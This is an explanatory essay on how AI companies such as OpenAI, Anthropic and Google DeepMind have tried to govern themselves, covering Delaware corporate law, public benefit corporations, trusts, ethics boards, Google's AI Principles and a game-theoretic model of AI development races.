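# How AI companies have tried to govern themselves, and why beneficial AI is hard to secure

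## What beneficial AI requires and how a company is controlled

AI companies govern themselves when they tie their work to a public purpose without waiting for a law to require it. Since 2014 they have tried ethics boards, nonprofit parents, limits on investors' profits, trusts, safety teams, written rules about when to stop, and outside assessors. Most of the record comes from three companies: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and began as a nonprofit; Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A developer, or lab, is a company or nonprofit that trains advanced AI models. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time.

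OpenAI and Anthropic make similar promises. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Gad Weiss quotes both promises and asks whether the companies' unusual structures can fulfill them, which depends partly on what "benefit" includes.

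### Three tasks in one word

Making AI beneficial involves three tasks. The first is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. This is a technical problem that current methods solve imperfectly. The second is deciding whose interests the system serves when the user, the paying customer and everyone else want different things. The third is sharing the gains from AI widely across society while avoiding severe harm, such as a model helping someone build a weapon.

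A company can do well at one of these and badly at another. Suppose a health insurer buys a model to review claims and instructs it to refuse every claim that has a paperwork error. If the model does this flawlessly, its developer has succeeded at alignment, but patients lose treatment over a missing signature because nobody gave their interests any weight.

Weiss quotes OpenAI's 2019 explanation of its mission, which was that it would mainly try to build safe AGI and share the benefits. This leaves open who decides what counts as a benefit, which in a company depends on who can overrule whom.

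### How an ordinary company works

Most American startups incorporate in Delaware, wherever their offices are, so Delaware corporate law matters most here. Stockholders own the company. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 212 Voting rights of stockholders; proxies; limitations* (2019), each share carries one vote unless the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding charter, provides otherwise. Stockholders use those votes mainly to elect directors at the annual meeting, where they have their biggest say in the business, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 211*, a page of an online law textbook.

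The directors then run the company or supervise the people who do, under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*. In practice, they appoint the chief executive and can dismiss one. Holders of a majority of the votes can remove a director with or without cause, but they usually need cause if the directors serve staggered terms. Stockholders cannot give the directors orders. Weiss notes that, by default, even a controlling stockholder can only replace the directors with others who may decide differently.

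Directors also get most of their information about the company from the executives they supervise. The Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. A board that is not told about a safety problem is therefore unlikely to act on it, and its members are unlikely to be held liable for failing to act.

Directors owe the company and its stockholders two legal duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and act with reasonable care; the duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and put the company's interests ahead of their own. In *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.*, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook (2026) of Delaware's business court restated that directors of an ordinary corporation must seek to maximize its long-term value for stockholders, and may consider employees, customers or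 the public only as a means to that end. When directors sell control of the company, a line of cases that began with *Revlon* in 1986 narrows this goal to getting the best price they reasonably can.

OpenAI and Anthropic both cited this apparent obstacle to a cautious AI company when they announced their unusual structures, but Weiss thinks they overstated it. An unsafe product brings lawsuits, bad publicity and regulators, so a director can nearly always defend a precaution as good for business. Courts rarely second-guess such a judgment, because under the business judgment rule, a stockholder who sues informed directors with no conflict of interest has to show bad faith or a decision so irrational that it wasted the company's assets. Venture capital investors rarely sue founders anyway, because they depend on their reputation among them.

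His argument is convincing for ordinary precautions. It is weaker for expensive ones that will never pay the company back, such as shelving a finished model that rivals are about to match. A director who openly did that for humanity's sake would have much weaker legal protection. The business judgment rule also permits precautions without requiring them, so it protects careless directors as well as careful ones.

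### Nonprofits and public benefit corporations

A nonprofit has no stockholders. Its directors owe their duties to its stated purpose, and they can turn down money that conflicts with it without giving any investor grounds to sue. State attorneys general supervise charities and can step in when one departs from its purpose. But a nonprofit has no shares to sell, so it has to rely on donations, loans and its own earnings. It can own a company that does sell shares. If the nonprofit keeps the votes, it elects the company's directors, and outside investors get a share of the profits without control.

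A public benefit corporation (PBC) is closer to an ordinary company. It is for-profit, and its stockholders elect the board. But under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. They do not have to put the public benefit first. The company must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted that benefit, but it does not have to share the report with anyone else unless its charter or bylaws require it.

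This law is weakest on enforcement. Directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is for, so a member of the public who thinks an AI company has betrayed its purpose has no claim. Only stockholders who hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. In a company listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. In a private company worth $100 billion, 2% is about $2 billion, and anyone who owns that much has a strong financial reason not to sue over the mission. Once the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough, an amount many individuals and foundations could put together.

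Even a plaintiff who can sue would still find it hard to win. Under the Delaware Code, a balancing decision satisfies a director's duties if it was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Delaware created the PBC in 2013, but no court there ruled on what PBC directors owe until Cook did in July 2026.

The case concerned MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students and has nothing to do with AI. It needed at least $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025 to meet its debt terms. Two funds that had already lent it nearly $109 million offered $20 million more. In return, they could convert the old debt into shares, eventually at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. The deal would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Stockholders who together owned more than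 half the company objected in writing and asked for a vote. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without a stockholder vote, and stockholders who owned nearly 30% of the company sued.

Cook dismissed the suit before trial. The plaintiffs had complained that the committee searched poorly for a better financial offer. He reasoned that this concerned only one of the interests PBC directors must balance, and that the complaint did not address how the committee had treated the others. He read the test of "ordinary, sound judgment" as the old standard for waste, under which a decision fails only if the company received literally nothing for what it gave. MPower had received cash it badly needed.

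The ruling does give PBC boards one freedom, because Cook held that the duty to get the best price in a sale of control does not bind their directors as it binds others. The board of an AI company that is a PBC could therefore, at least in principle, refuse the highest bidder and sell to a more careful one. Cook left open whether courts would examine such a sale more closely than an everyday decision. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, concluded that a PBC board should have significant protection if it acts rationally, with good information and without conflicts. They are practicing corporate lawyers, and Amy Simmerman helped design Anthropic's trust. Their reading seems right, but the same protection would cover a board that gave safety very little weight.

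It remains unclear how a suit over the mission itself would go. MPower's stockholders sued over the dilution of their shares, and Weiss, writing before the ruling, found no reported Delaware case in which anyone had tried to enforce a PBC's social purpose. Cook noted that the plaintiffs could have demanded the company's internal records before suing but chose not to, so they had no facts to support their late claim that the committee had done no balancing. A stockholder who obtained damning minutes would have a stronger case. Even then, the Delaware Code bars courts from treating a failure to balance as bad faith or disloyalty when they apply the rules that shield directors from personal liability. The bar does not apply if the director had a conflict of interest, and a company that wants its mission to be easier to enforce can remove it in its charter.

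### Trusts and shares that separate votes from money

Since the duty is so hard to enforce, much depends on who elects the directors. The Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* lets a company issue classes of stock with full votes, limited votes or none. Founders have used this for years to keep control while selling most of the company. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 151* gives Google and Facebook as examples, with ten votes on each founder's share and one vote or none on the public's. If a founder holds 10 of a company's 100 shares at ten votes each, and the other 90 shares carry one vote each, the founder has 100 votes to everyone else's 90.

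Voting power in a company can be completely separate from a financial stake in it. A charter may give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, even a majority of the board. Under the Delaware Code, only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. The class might carry almost no claim on profits. If its holder has no financial stake in the company, the company has a mission guardian, which is a person or body with power over the company whose job is to protect its stated purpose.

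A purpose trust is one way to hold such shares. In a classic trust, trustees manage property for the benefit of particular people. A purpose trust, where state law permits it, serves a cause instead, and its trustees must use their powers, including any votes on shares, to advance that cause. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, is a purpose trust. The protection depends on who chooses the trustees and on the terms of the trust and the company's charter, which somebody can usually amend.

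Independence also has a drawback. Weiss points out that harm can come from ignorance as well as greed, and that outsiders with no money at stake will often know less about the technology than the founders do. A guardian who wants to stop a dangerous release may fail to recognize it.

### Why computing power makes developers depend on investors

All of this describes formal power, but developers also need money, in amounts that few other startups have needed, because training and running large models takes huge quantities of computing power. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) links the billions that investors have put into AI companies to this cost. OpenAI gave the same reason for taking on investors in 2019, and by 2024 Microsoft had reportedly committed more than $13 billion to it. Anthropic raised $580 million in its second major funding round, in 2022, when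 the median startup at that stage raised $23 million. Google DeepMind can draw on Google's profits, so it depends on its parent company rather than on outside investors.

In a typical startup, as Fan and Nguyen describe it, investors receive board seats and preferred shares in return for their money. Preferred shares carry special privileges, and their holders are paid before ordinary stockholders. Investors also commonly get vetoes over major decisions. Control of the board tends to shift toward them with each funding round, from the founders to a shared board and sometimes to an investor majority.

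A mission guardian may have the formal power to block that drift, but it cannot make anyone invest. A developer that spends far more than it earns has to raise money again before the last round runs out, and an investor who dislikes a decision can decline to take part. Weiss argues that even guardians whose interests match society's perfectly may give way if the company would otherwise fail. The pressure is especially strong when the investors are large technology companies that also sell AI developers computing power. These companies often care less about dividends than about early access to new models or customers for their data centers, and either aim can make them push for speed.

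MPower shows how much control investors can gain. Along with their shares, the two funds won the right to appoint seven directors, and the company now needs their written consent to issue stock, borrow, merge, amend its charter, or hire and fire managers. MPower is still a PBC with the same public purpose, but its lenders decide who interprets that purpose. An AI developer with eager investors is in a far stronger position than MPower, a student lender that was one day from breaching its debt terms. Early investors were so keen to fund OpenAI and Anthropic that they accepted structures they would have refused elsewhere. But Weiss also observes that as OpenAI needed more capital, its investors gained bargaining power and objected more to its structure.

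Developers have relied on four kinds of safeguard against these pressures, and each has a different weak point.

- Control structures, such as a nonprofit parent or a trust, decide who can replace the directors. They can keep a model off the market but cannot make it aligned.
- Safety teams are employees who study alignment or test models before release. They know the systems well, and they work for executives who set their budgets.
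- Written rules commit a developer in advance to extra protections, or to a halt, if a model shows a dangerous ability. The developer usually writes these rules itself and can rewrite them.
- Outside access lets people from other organizations test models or inspect the developer's work. Unless a law requires it, the developer chooses whom to let in and negotiates what they may publish.

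## Google and DeepMind from 2014: ethics boards, principles and a failed bid for independence

DeepMind was the first leading AI lab to try to limit what its owner could do with its work. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 to build AGI, and Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million. The sale gave Google all the shares and therefore all the votes, so the founders tried to protect their mission with a contract.

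### The ethics board

The journalist Hal Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* (2019) that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before Google bought DeepMind. The agreement barred Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. If DeepMind built AGI, an Ethics Board would control the core technology. One of Hodson's anonymous sources considered this solid legal protection, and another said that all three founders sat on the board. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), an account of his resignation, the research scientist Turner writes that Google also promised never to use DeepMind's AI for military purposes.

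The public learned of the board only through a leak to a news site. The Guardian reported in January 2017 that DeepMind had refused for three years to say who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had officially met. According to Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017), the board convened in early 2016. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch, who says the board met once, informally, in 2015 and that the companies then effectively abandoned it. Both meetings may have happened. Nobody has publicly described any decision by the board.

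In October 2017 DeepMind also launched a research unit called Ethics & Society. Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote in the announcement, *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, that technologists must take responsibility for the social impact of their work. The unit studied that impact and had no part in the board's control over AGI.

Even an active board would have had a narrow role, because the agreement, as Hodson describes it, concerned a technology that did not exist yet, and Google still controlled DeepMind's budget. The agreement has never become public, so outsiders cannot tell who would decide whether a system counted as AGI. Hassabis probably got more protection from his staff than from the agreement. Many of them felt closer to him than to Google and might have followed him to a competitor if he had left.

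### The bid for a separate legal status

DeepMind's leaders then spent years trying to get a legal structure of their own. Turner describes a plan for DeepMind to leave Google and answer to a semi-independent board. The founders also suggested making it a nonprofit in legal form, because they thought no single corporation should control powerful AI. British charities are often companies limited by guarantee, which have no shareholders, but have members who promise to pay a small sum if the company fails.

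In late April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks. The Wall Street Journal broke the news in May, and Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* excerpts its article.

Google has not explained its refusal in any detail, but money was an obvious reason. Hodson found that DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017. It spent £200 million on staff that year and billed only £54 million to other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent since 2015. If DeepMind had become a nonprofit, Google would probably have had to keep paying for it while giving up its claim on whatever it built. DeepMind's founders were in a weak position to insist, since they had already sold their shares and still needed Google's computing power. OpenAI's founders, who started their lab in 2015 partly as a counterweight to Google, made it a nonprofit before they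 took any investors' money.

Hassabis concluded that he should stop negotiating over structures and build trust with Google's leaders instead. Kirsch quotes him as saying "safety isn't about governance structures", and Turner quotes him doubting that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis. Turner replies that an executive faces the same crisis with less transparency and worse incentives, such as company stock and friendships with colleagues. He also points out that Hassabis adopted this view only after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had turned him down.

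Hassabis could still be right despite the timing, because boards do fail. But personal trust depends on particular people staying in their jobs. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, to form Google DeepMind under Hassabis. He stepped down as chief executive in August 2026.

### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

DeepMind's health division had a different kind of safeguard. Suleyman launched the division in February 2016 to build Streams, an app that warned hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. Streams needed confidential records from Britain's National Health Service, so he also appointed an Independent Review Panel of well-known people from health care and technology. Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, chaired it. The reviewers could question staff, examine contracts, commission outside audits and publish their findings, but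 they could not block a product or a contract.

The panel published two annual reports. In 2017 it criticized the unclear terms of DeepMind's original data-sharing agreement with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust. The same summer, Britain's information commissioner found that the trust had broken data protection law. In 2018 the panel warned that DeepMind Health could gain excessive monopoly power and urged the division to explain its business model and its ties to Alphabet.

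Members disagreed about whether this amounted to oversight. Mike Bracken quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing, according to Hodson's sources. He had asked Suleyman to give the reviewers the powers of non-executive directors, who sit on a company's board without managing the business, and Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Huppert thought the panel was a more radical form of governance than Bracken had expected, because its members owed DeepMind no confidentiality. Unlike most directors, they could embarrass the company by speaking openly, but they had no vote and could not stop it from acting.

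In November 2018 Google announced a new division, Google Health, and five days later it emerged that DeepMind Health would become part of it. The partner hospitals had three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that nobody would ever link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind said that no contract would move without the hospital's consent, and that Google could not use the data for other products. Five months before the announcement, the panel's members had identified the parent company as a risk. The panel was disbanded as part of the move, on the grounds that a British panel did not suit a global business.

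### Project Maven and the AI Principles

Google published its best-known AI rules, the AI Principles, in June 2018, after employees protested its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the project and several resigned, which eventually forced Google to drop the contract (Fortune, 2026). A section of the principles headed "Applications we will not pursue" ruled out weapons mainly meant to injure people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

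Google withdrew from the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract that year, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, although it also lacked some of the required security certifications. DeepMind, its founders and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Nobody outside Google could enforce the principles or the pledge, and Google could rewrite the principles at any time because they were company policy.

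### The outside council of 2019

On March 26, 2019, Google named eight outsiders to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. They were to meet four times that year and advise on difficult cases under the principles.

Employees objected most to Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. More than 2,000 of them signed a petition to remove her. Critics also objected to the head of a drone company. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, declined his seat. James's defenders thought a council on AI's effects on society needed conservative members too. On April 4, before the council had met, Google dissolved it, saying it could not work as intended in the current environment.

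Google had picked every member, so employees saw each appointment as an endorsement. The council could only give advice, so its members had little authority to defend once the protest began. Staff pressure, which had forced Google to adopt rules on weapons a year earlier, now led it to drop its outside advisers. Google did not replace them with a council that its critics would accept.

### The Ethical AI team

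Google also employed researchers to study the harms of AI, including an Ethical AI team led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. It covered the models' energy use, the biases they absorb from their training text and the way fluent output can mislead readers. Google was investing heavily in these models, and its managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees.

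Gebru left Google that December, but she and the company disagree about whether she resigned. Dean said she and her co-authors had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, although internal reviewers needed two weeks, and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He said Gebru set conditions for staying, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper. Google refused and said it was accepting her resignation. Gebru said she had not resigned, but had offered to agree on a departure date after her vacation if Google rejected her conditions. She said the company instead ended her employment immediately, citing an email in which she had criticized its diversity efforts to colleagues.

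Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by copying confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. She said she had tried to raise concerns about racial and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

The two sides agree that managers decided whether the paper could appear under Google's name. Some internal review is reasonable at any company, and a rushed submission is a fair complaint. But the researchers had nobody independent to appeal to when their managers rejected work that was critical of an important Google technology. Google later revised its review process, and in May 2021 it announced plans to double the number of people working on AI ethics, though the larger group still reported to Google's management.

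### The end of the weapons pledge

On February 4, 2025, Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new AI Principles that dropped the bans on weapons and surveillance. He argued that companies needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail in AI. According to Turner, the new test is whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Unlike a ban, this test doesn't establish in advance which contracts staff should refuse, so the decision depends on whoever weighs the benefits and harms.

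A Pentagon contract tested the change in 2026. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "all lawful uses" of their models. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. More than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Employees Sign Petition Urging CEO to Reject AI Deal* (2026).

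Turner tried to get Google to make a counteroffer. He wrote 25 pages of contract terms and proposed a review body that would advise on such deals. Executives could overrule it, but an annual report to all AI employees would disclose that they had. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy officials evaluate the proposal. Turner says they passed him on to junior colleagues and never gave him an answer. In late April he learned from a group chat that Google had signed the deal.

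Turner says the contract states only that the Pentagon "should not" use the models for certain purposes, wording that does not bind the Pentagon. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he added that Google cannot veto uses and must modify its safety filters at the government's request. Turner is arguing a case and gives only his side of private conversations, but the deal and the anger over it are not in doubt. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that multiple employees had publicly said they resigned because of the deal.

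Hassabis told staff that nothing had changed about the principles. That is hard to reconcile with the revision he had announced, which removed two explicit bans. Google's internal ethics review still stops some projects, and Turner acknowledges that the company stopped bidding for a drone contract after such a review. He argues that reviewers can judge a project that is obviously a weapon, but not uses that a customer never discloses.

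Staff had less influence than in 2018. Current and former employees told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power. In May 2026 researchers at DeepMind were trying to form a union, and one of them hoped the union could win a seat in the company's ethics reviews or even on Alphabet's board. The earlier protest still had some effect. Turner quotes a New York Times report that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had walked away from a military contract before.

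### Google DeepMind's councils in 2026

Google DeepMind now depends on internal committees. Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) and Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* web page (as of March 2026) describe them.

| Body | Who is on it | Published role |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Chaired by the lab's chief operating officer and its vice president for responsibility | Checks research, projects and partnerships against the AI Principles and advises teams |
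| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg | Works with the other council on extreme risks from future AGI |
| Launch Review forum | Members not named | Approves model releases |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors | Makes recommendations on AGI to Alphabet's board and to management |

Only the Launch Review forum has a stated power to approve anything, so it can presumably also refuse. Google does not explain who can overrule the forum. Google DeepMind also has a safety framework for dangerous model abilities, but the company writes that itself too. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, describes the unusual control structures of OpenAI and Anthropic at length, but describes Google DeepMind as a for-profit company that is part of Google.

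These descriptions predate a reorganization in August 2026. Hassabis became chair, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over its daily management and now reports to Pichai. In Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis said he would work with Pichai on AGI strategy and advise the lab's leaders. *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several engineers feared the lab was losing its separation from Google. Google disputed this and said DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

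Later that month Google moved DeepMind's responsibility unit, about 90 people, into the division that runs its lobbying and public policy. The unit's work includes testing models for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Its staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and make it harder to see what the model developers were building, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026).

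In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024), the legal researcher Nicholas Caputo proposed protections against this kind of pressure. He modelled them on the US Federal Reserve, whose governors serve long terms and whose budget does not depend on Congress. A lab's safety staff would likewise be hard to remove, have their own funds and report directly to the board. Google has not announced protections like these for its councils, although Alphabet directors sit on the AGI Futures Council. Caputo accepts that such bodies would slow a company down, and he still wants outside regulation. His protections would be weak at Google if management could repeal them as easily as it repealed the weapons ban.

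A review body that its parent company can dissolve is still useful when executives want to avoid harm but have missed a problem. Its members can see internal documents and delay a launch, and if they are free to publish, as Huppert's panel was, they can make bad advice and broken promises embarrassing. They cannot stop the parent company once it has decided. The hospitals that used Streams had more power than the reviewers because Google needed the hospitals' consent to take over their contracts.

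## The race model and OpenAI's first design, 2013 to 2019

DeepMind would have had competitors even if it had been fully independent of Google. Any developer that expects a careless rival to build AGI first has a reason to cut its own precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a small mathematical model of this problem two years before OpenAI began. The model helps explain what OpenAI's founders were trying to avoid and where their design was likely to fail.

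### How a race erodes safety

In the model, several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

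A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team values a rival's safe success as much as its own when e = 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, since that is its chance of a safe win. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking pays when

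s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore keep its lead with a safety level as high as Δ/e. If it is more careful than that, the runner-up cuts its own precautions to get ahead, the leader does the same, and both keep cutting. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader ends up at s = min(1, Δ/e).

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and e = 0.5, its safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. Both figures follow from the formula Armstrong and colleagues give for this case, and the payoffs confirm them. When e = 0.5, the runner-up would get 0.2 by overtaking and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by holding back, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, overtaking would be worth 0.3 and holding back only 0.25, so the race would resume.

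The runner-up never wins in this equilibrium, but its presence makes the leader less safe. With e = 0.5, both would gain from a binding deal that let the leader win at full safety. The leader's payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.5. Without such a deal, neither can trust the other to slow down.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the overall risk when each team's capability is a random value between 0 and a maximum they call µ. A high µ means skill matters more than skimping on safety. With µ = 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

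| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous because the best two tend to be closer in capability. When µ is 2, the average gap between them is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

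The researchers were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing has less reason to gamble. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

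This result is a problem for anyone who wants AI companies to be more open, because rivals can also learn from published test scores who is ahead. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, and trust lowers enmity. They suggest that teams share technology, agree on common aims or merge, and that researchers favor technical approaches in which taking risks adds little speed.

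### Objections to the model

In the model, precautions only slow a team down, but in practice some of them also make the product work. A commenter on *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, argued that developers will need to be safe in at least some respects to be effective in the real world. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, develop the economic side of this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019).

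Besides the business reasons for caution that Weiss gives, customers pay less for products they know to be unsafe. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because these pressures make failures expensive for the companies.

They expect the same pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily judge how risky a complex model is, and its developer may not know either. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, such as a defendant whom a court's biased software rates as dangerous. A disaster could also cost more than the company can pay, so it may give too little weight to the worst cases. Companies therefore have a stronger market incentive to fix a chatbot that gets facts wrong than to prevent a rare catastrophe.

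Being first may also matter less than Armstrong and colleagues assumed. A company that enters a market later can build on the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for the rules to become clear. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh the benefits of going first. They also point out that AI development may have no point at which one company wins for good. Companies would still have a reason to hurry if they were competing indefinitely to stay ahead.

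Another objection is that talk of a race can help create one. Askell and colleagues warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling, and that distrust grows as each company responds to the others' suspicion. A developer that is sure its rivals will cut corners has little reason to be the only careful one.

### Making care pay

Askell and colleagues describe careful AI development as a collective action problem, in which companies would all be better off if they were all careful, but each expects to gain by being careless. They compare what a company can expect from being careful or careless, given how likely it thinks its rival is to be careful.

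Suppose two companies each get 3 if both are careful and 1 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the careless one gets 4. A company that thinks its rival will be careful with probability p can expect 3p from being careful and 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, from being careless. It does better by being careless, however much it trusts its rival. If fines and lost customers reduce the reward for being the only careless company from 4 to 2, the company can expect p + 1 from being careless. The better choice then depends on trust, because being careful is better only when p is above one half.

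Askell and colleagues propose four remedies. Companies and others should correct false beliefs about AI development, such as exaggerated ideas of how much rivals' interests conflict. Developers should work together on shared research and engineering problems, open more of their work to appropriate oversight, and create stronger incentives to follow ethical and safety standards. Developers can do all of this and still compete on the quality of their products.

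Older industries offer some evidence on whether such cooperation lasts. The American chemical industry has a voluntary safety program called Responsible Care, and nuclear power companies have the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Askell and colleagues report that the nuclear program generally has the better reputation, and suggest this may be because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real penalties. AI developers had no comparable regulator in 2019, so their promises to one another depended mostly on goodwill.

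### The nonprofit of 2015

OpenAI began with the assumption that nobody could prevent the race. Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk in May 2015 that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI, so he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of emails made public mainly through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

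Altman proposed that a nonprofit hold the technology on behalf of the world. In June he suggested a governing group of five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, who would decide what served "the good of the world" when the answer was not obvious. Researchers would receive shares in Y Combinator, so their wealth would not depend on what they built.

By November the plan was for a Delaware nonprofit. Altman, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever would sit on its board and elect two outsiders. According to an email published by OpenAI (2024), Altman also intended the bylaws to require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Musk doubted the structure and preferred an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it. The founders went ahead with the nonprofit and announced OpenAI in December.

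In the race model, adding a team usually raises the risk, and OpenAI's founders had added one. They were betting that they would be more careful than Google and stay that way under the same pressure. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and turn attention toward "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". A commenter on the *OpenAI Email Archives* argued instead that Musk's decision to back OpenAI had dramatically intensified a race in which DeepMind previously had no real competition. That seems at least partly right, although Google was already investing heavily in AI and other competitors might have appeared anyway.

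The nonprofit also depended on AGI being cheap enough for donors to fund. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people and that large computing clusters mattered less. But in June 2017 he wrote that the smallest cluster a competitive lab needed had become 10 to 100 times larger. In July he wanted to expand OpenAI's stock of graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, from 600 to 5,000. He thought AGI might ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware, though $10 billion was far more than the founders had planned to raise as a charity.

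### The 2017 dispute over control

Musk told Brockman in July 2017 that a nonprofit had been the right structure at first but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed, and the founders began negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be its chief executive and majority owner. Shivon Zilis, his liaison with OpenAI, wrote that he seemed "fairly non-negotiable" on a stake of 50% to 60%.

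In September Musk proposed that he would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He expected to have a quarter of the influence once the board had about 16 members, and called that share his minimum comfort level. His wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the new venture on September 15.

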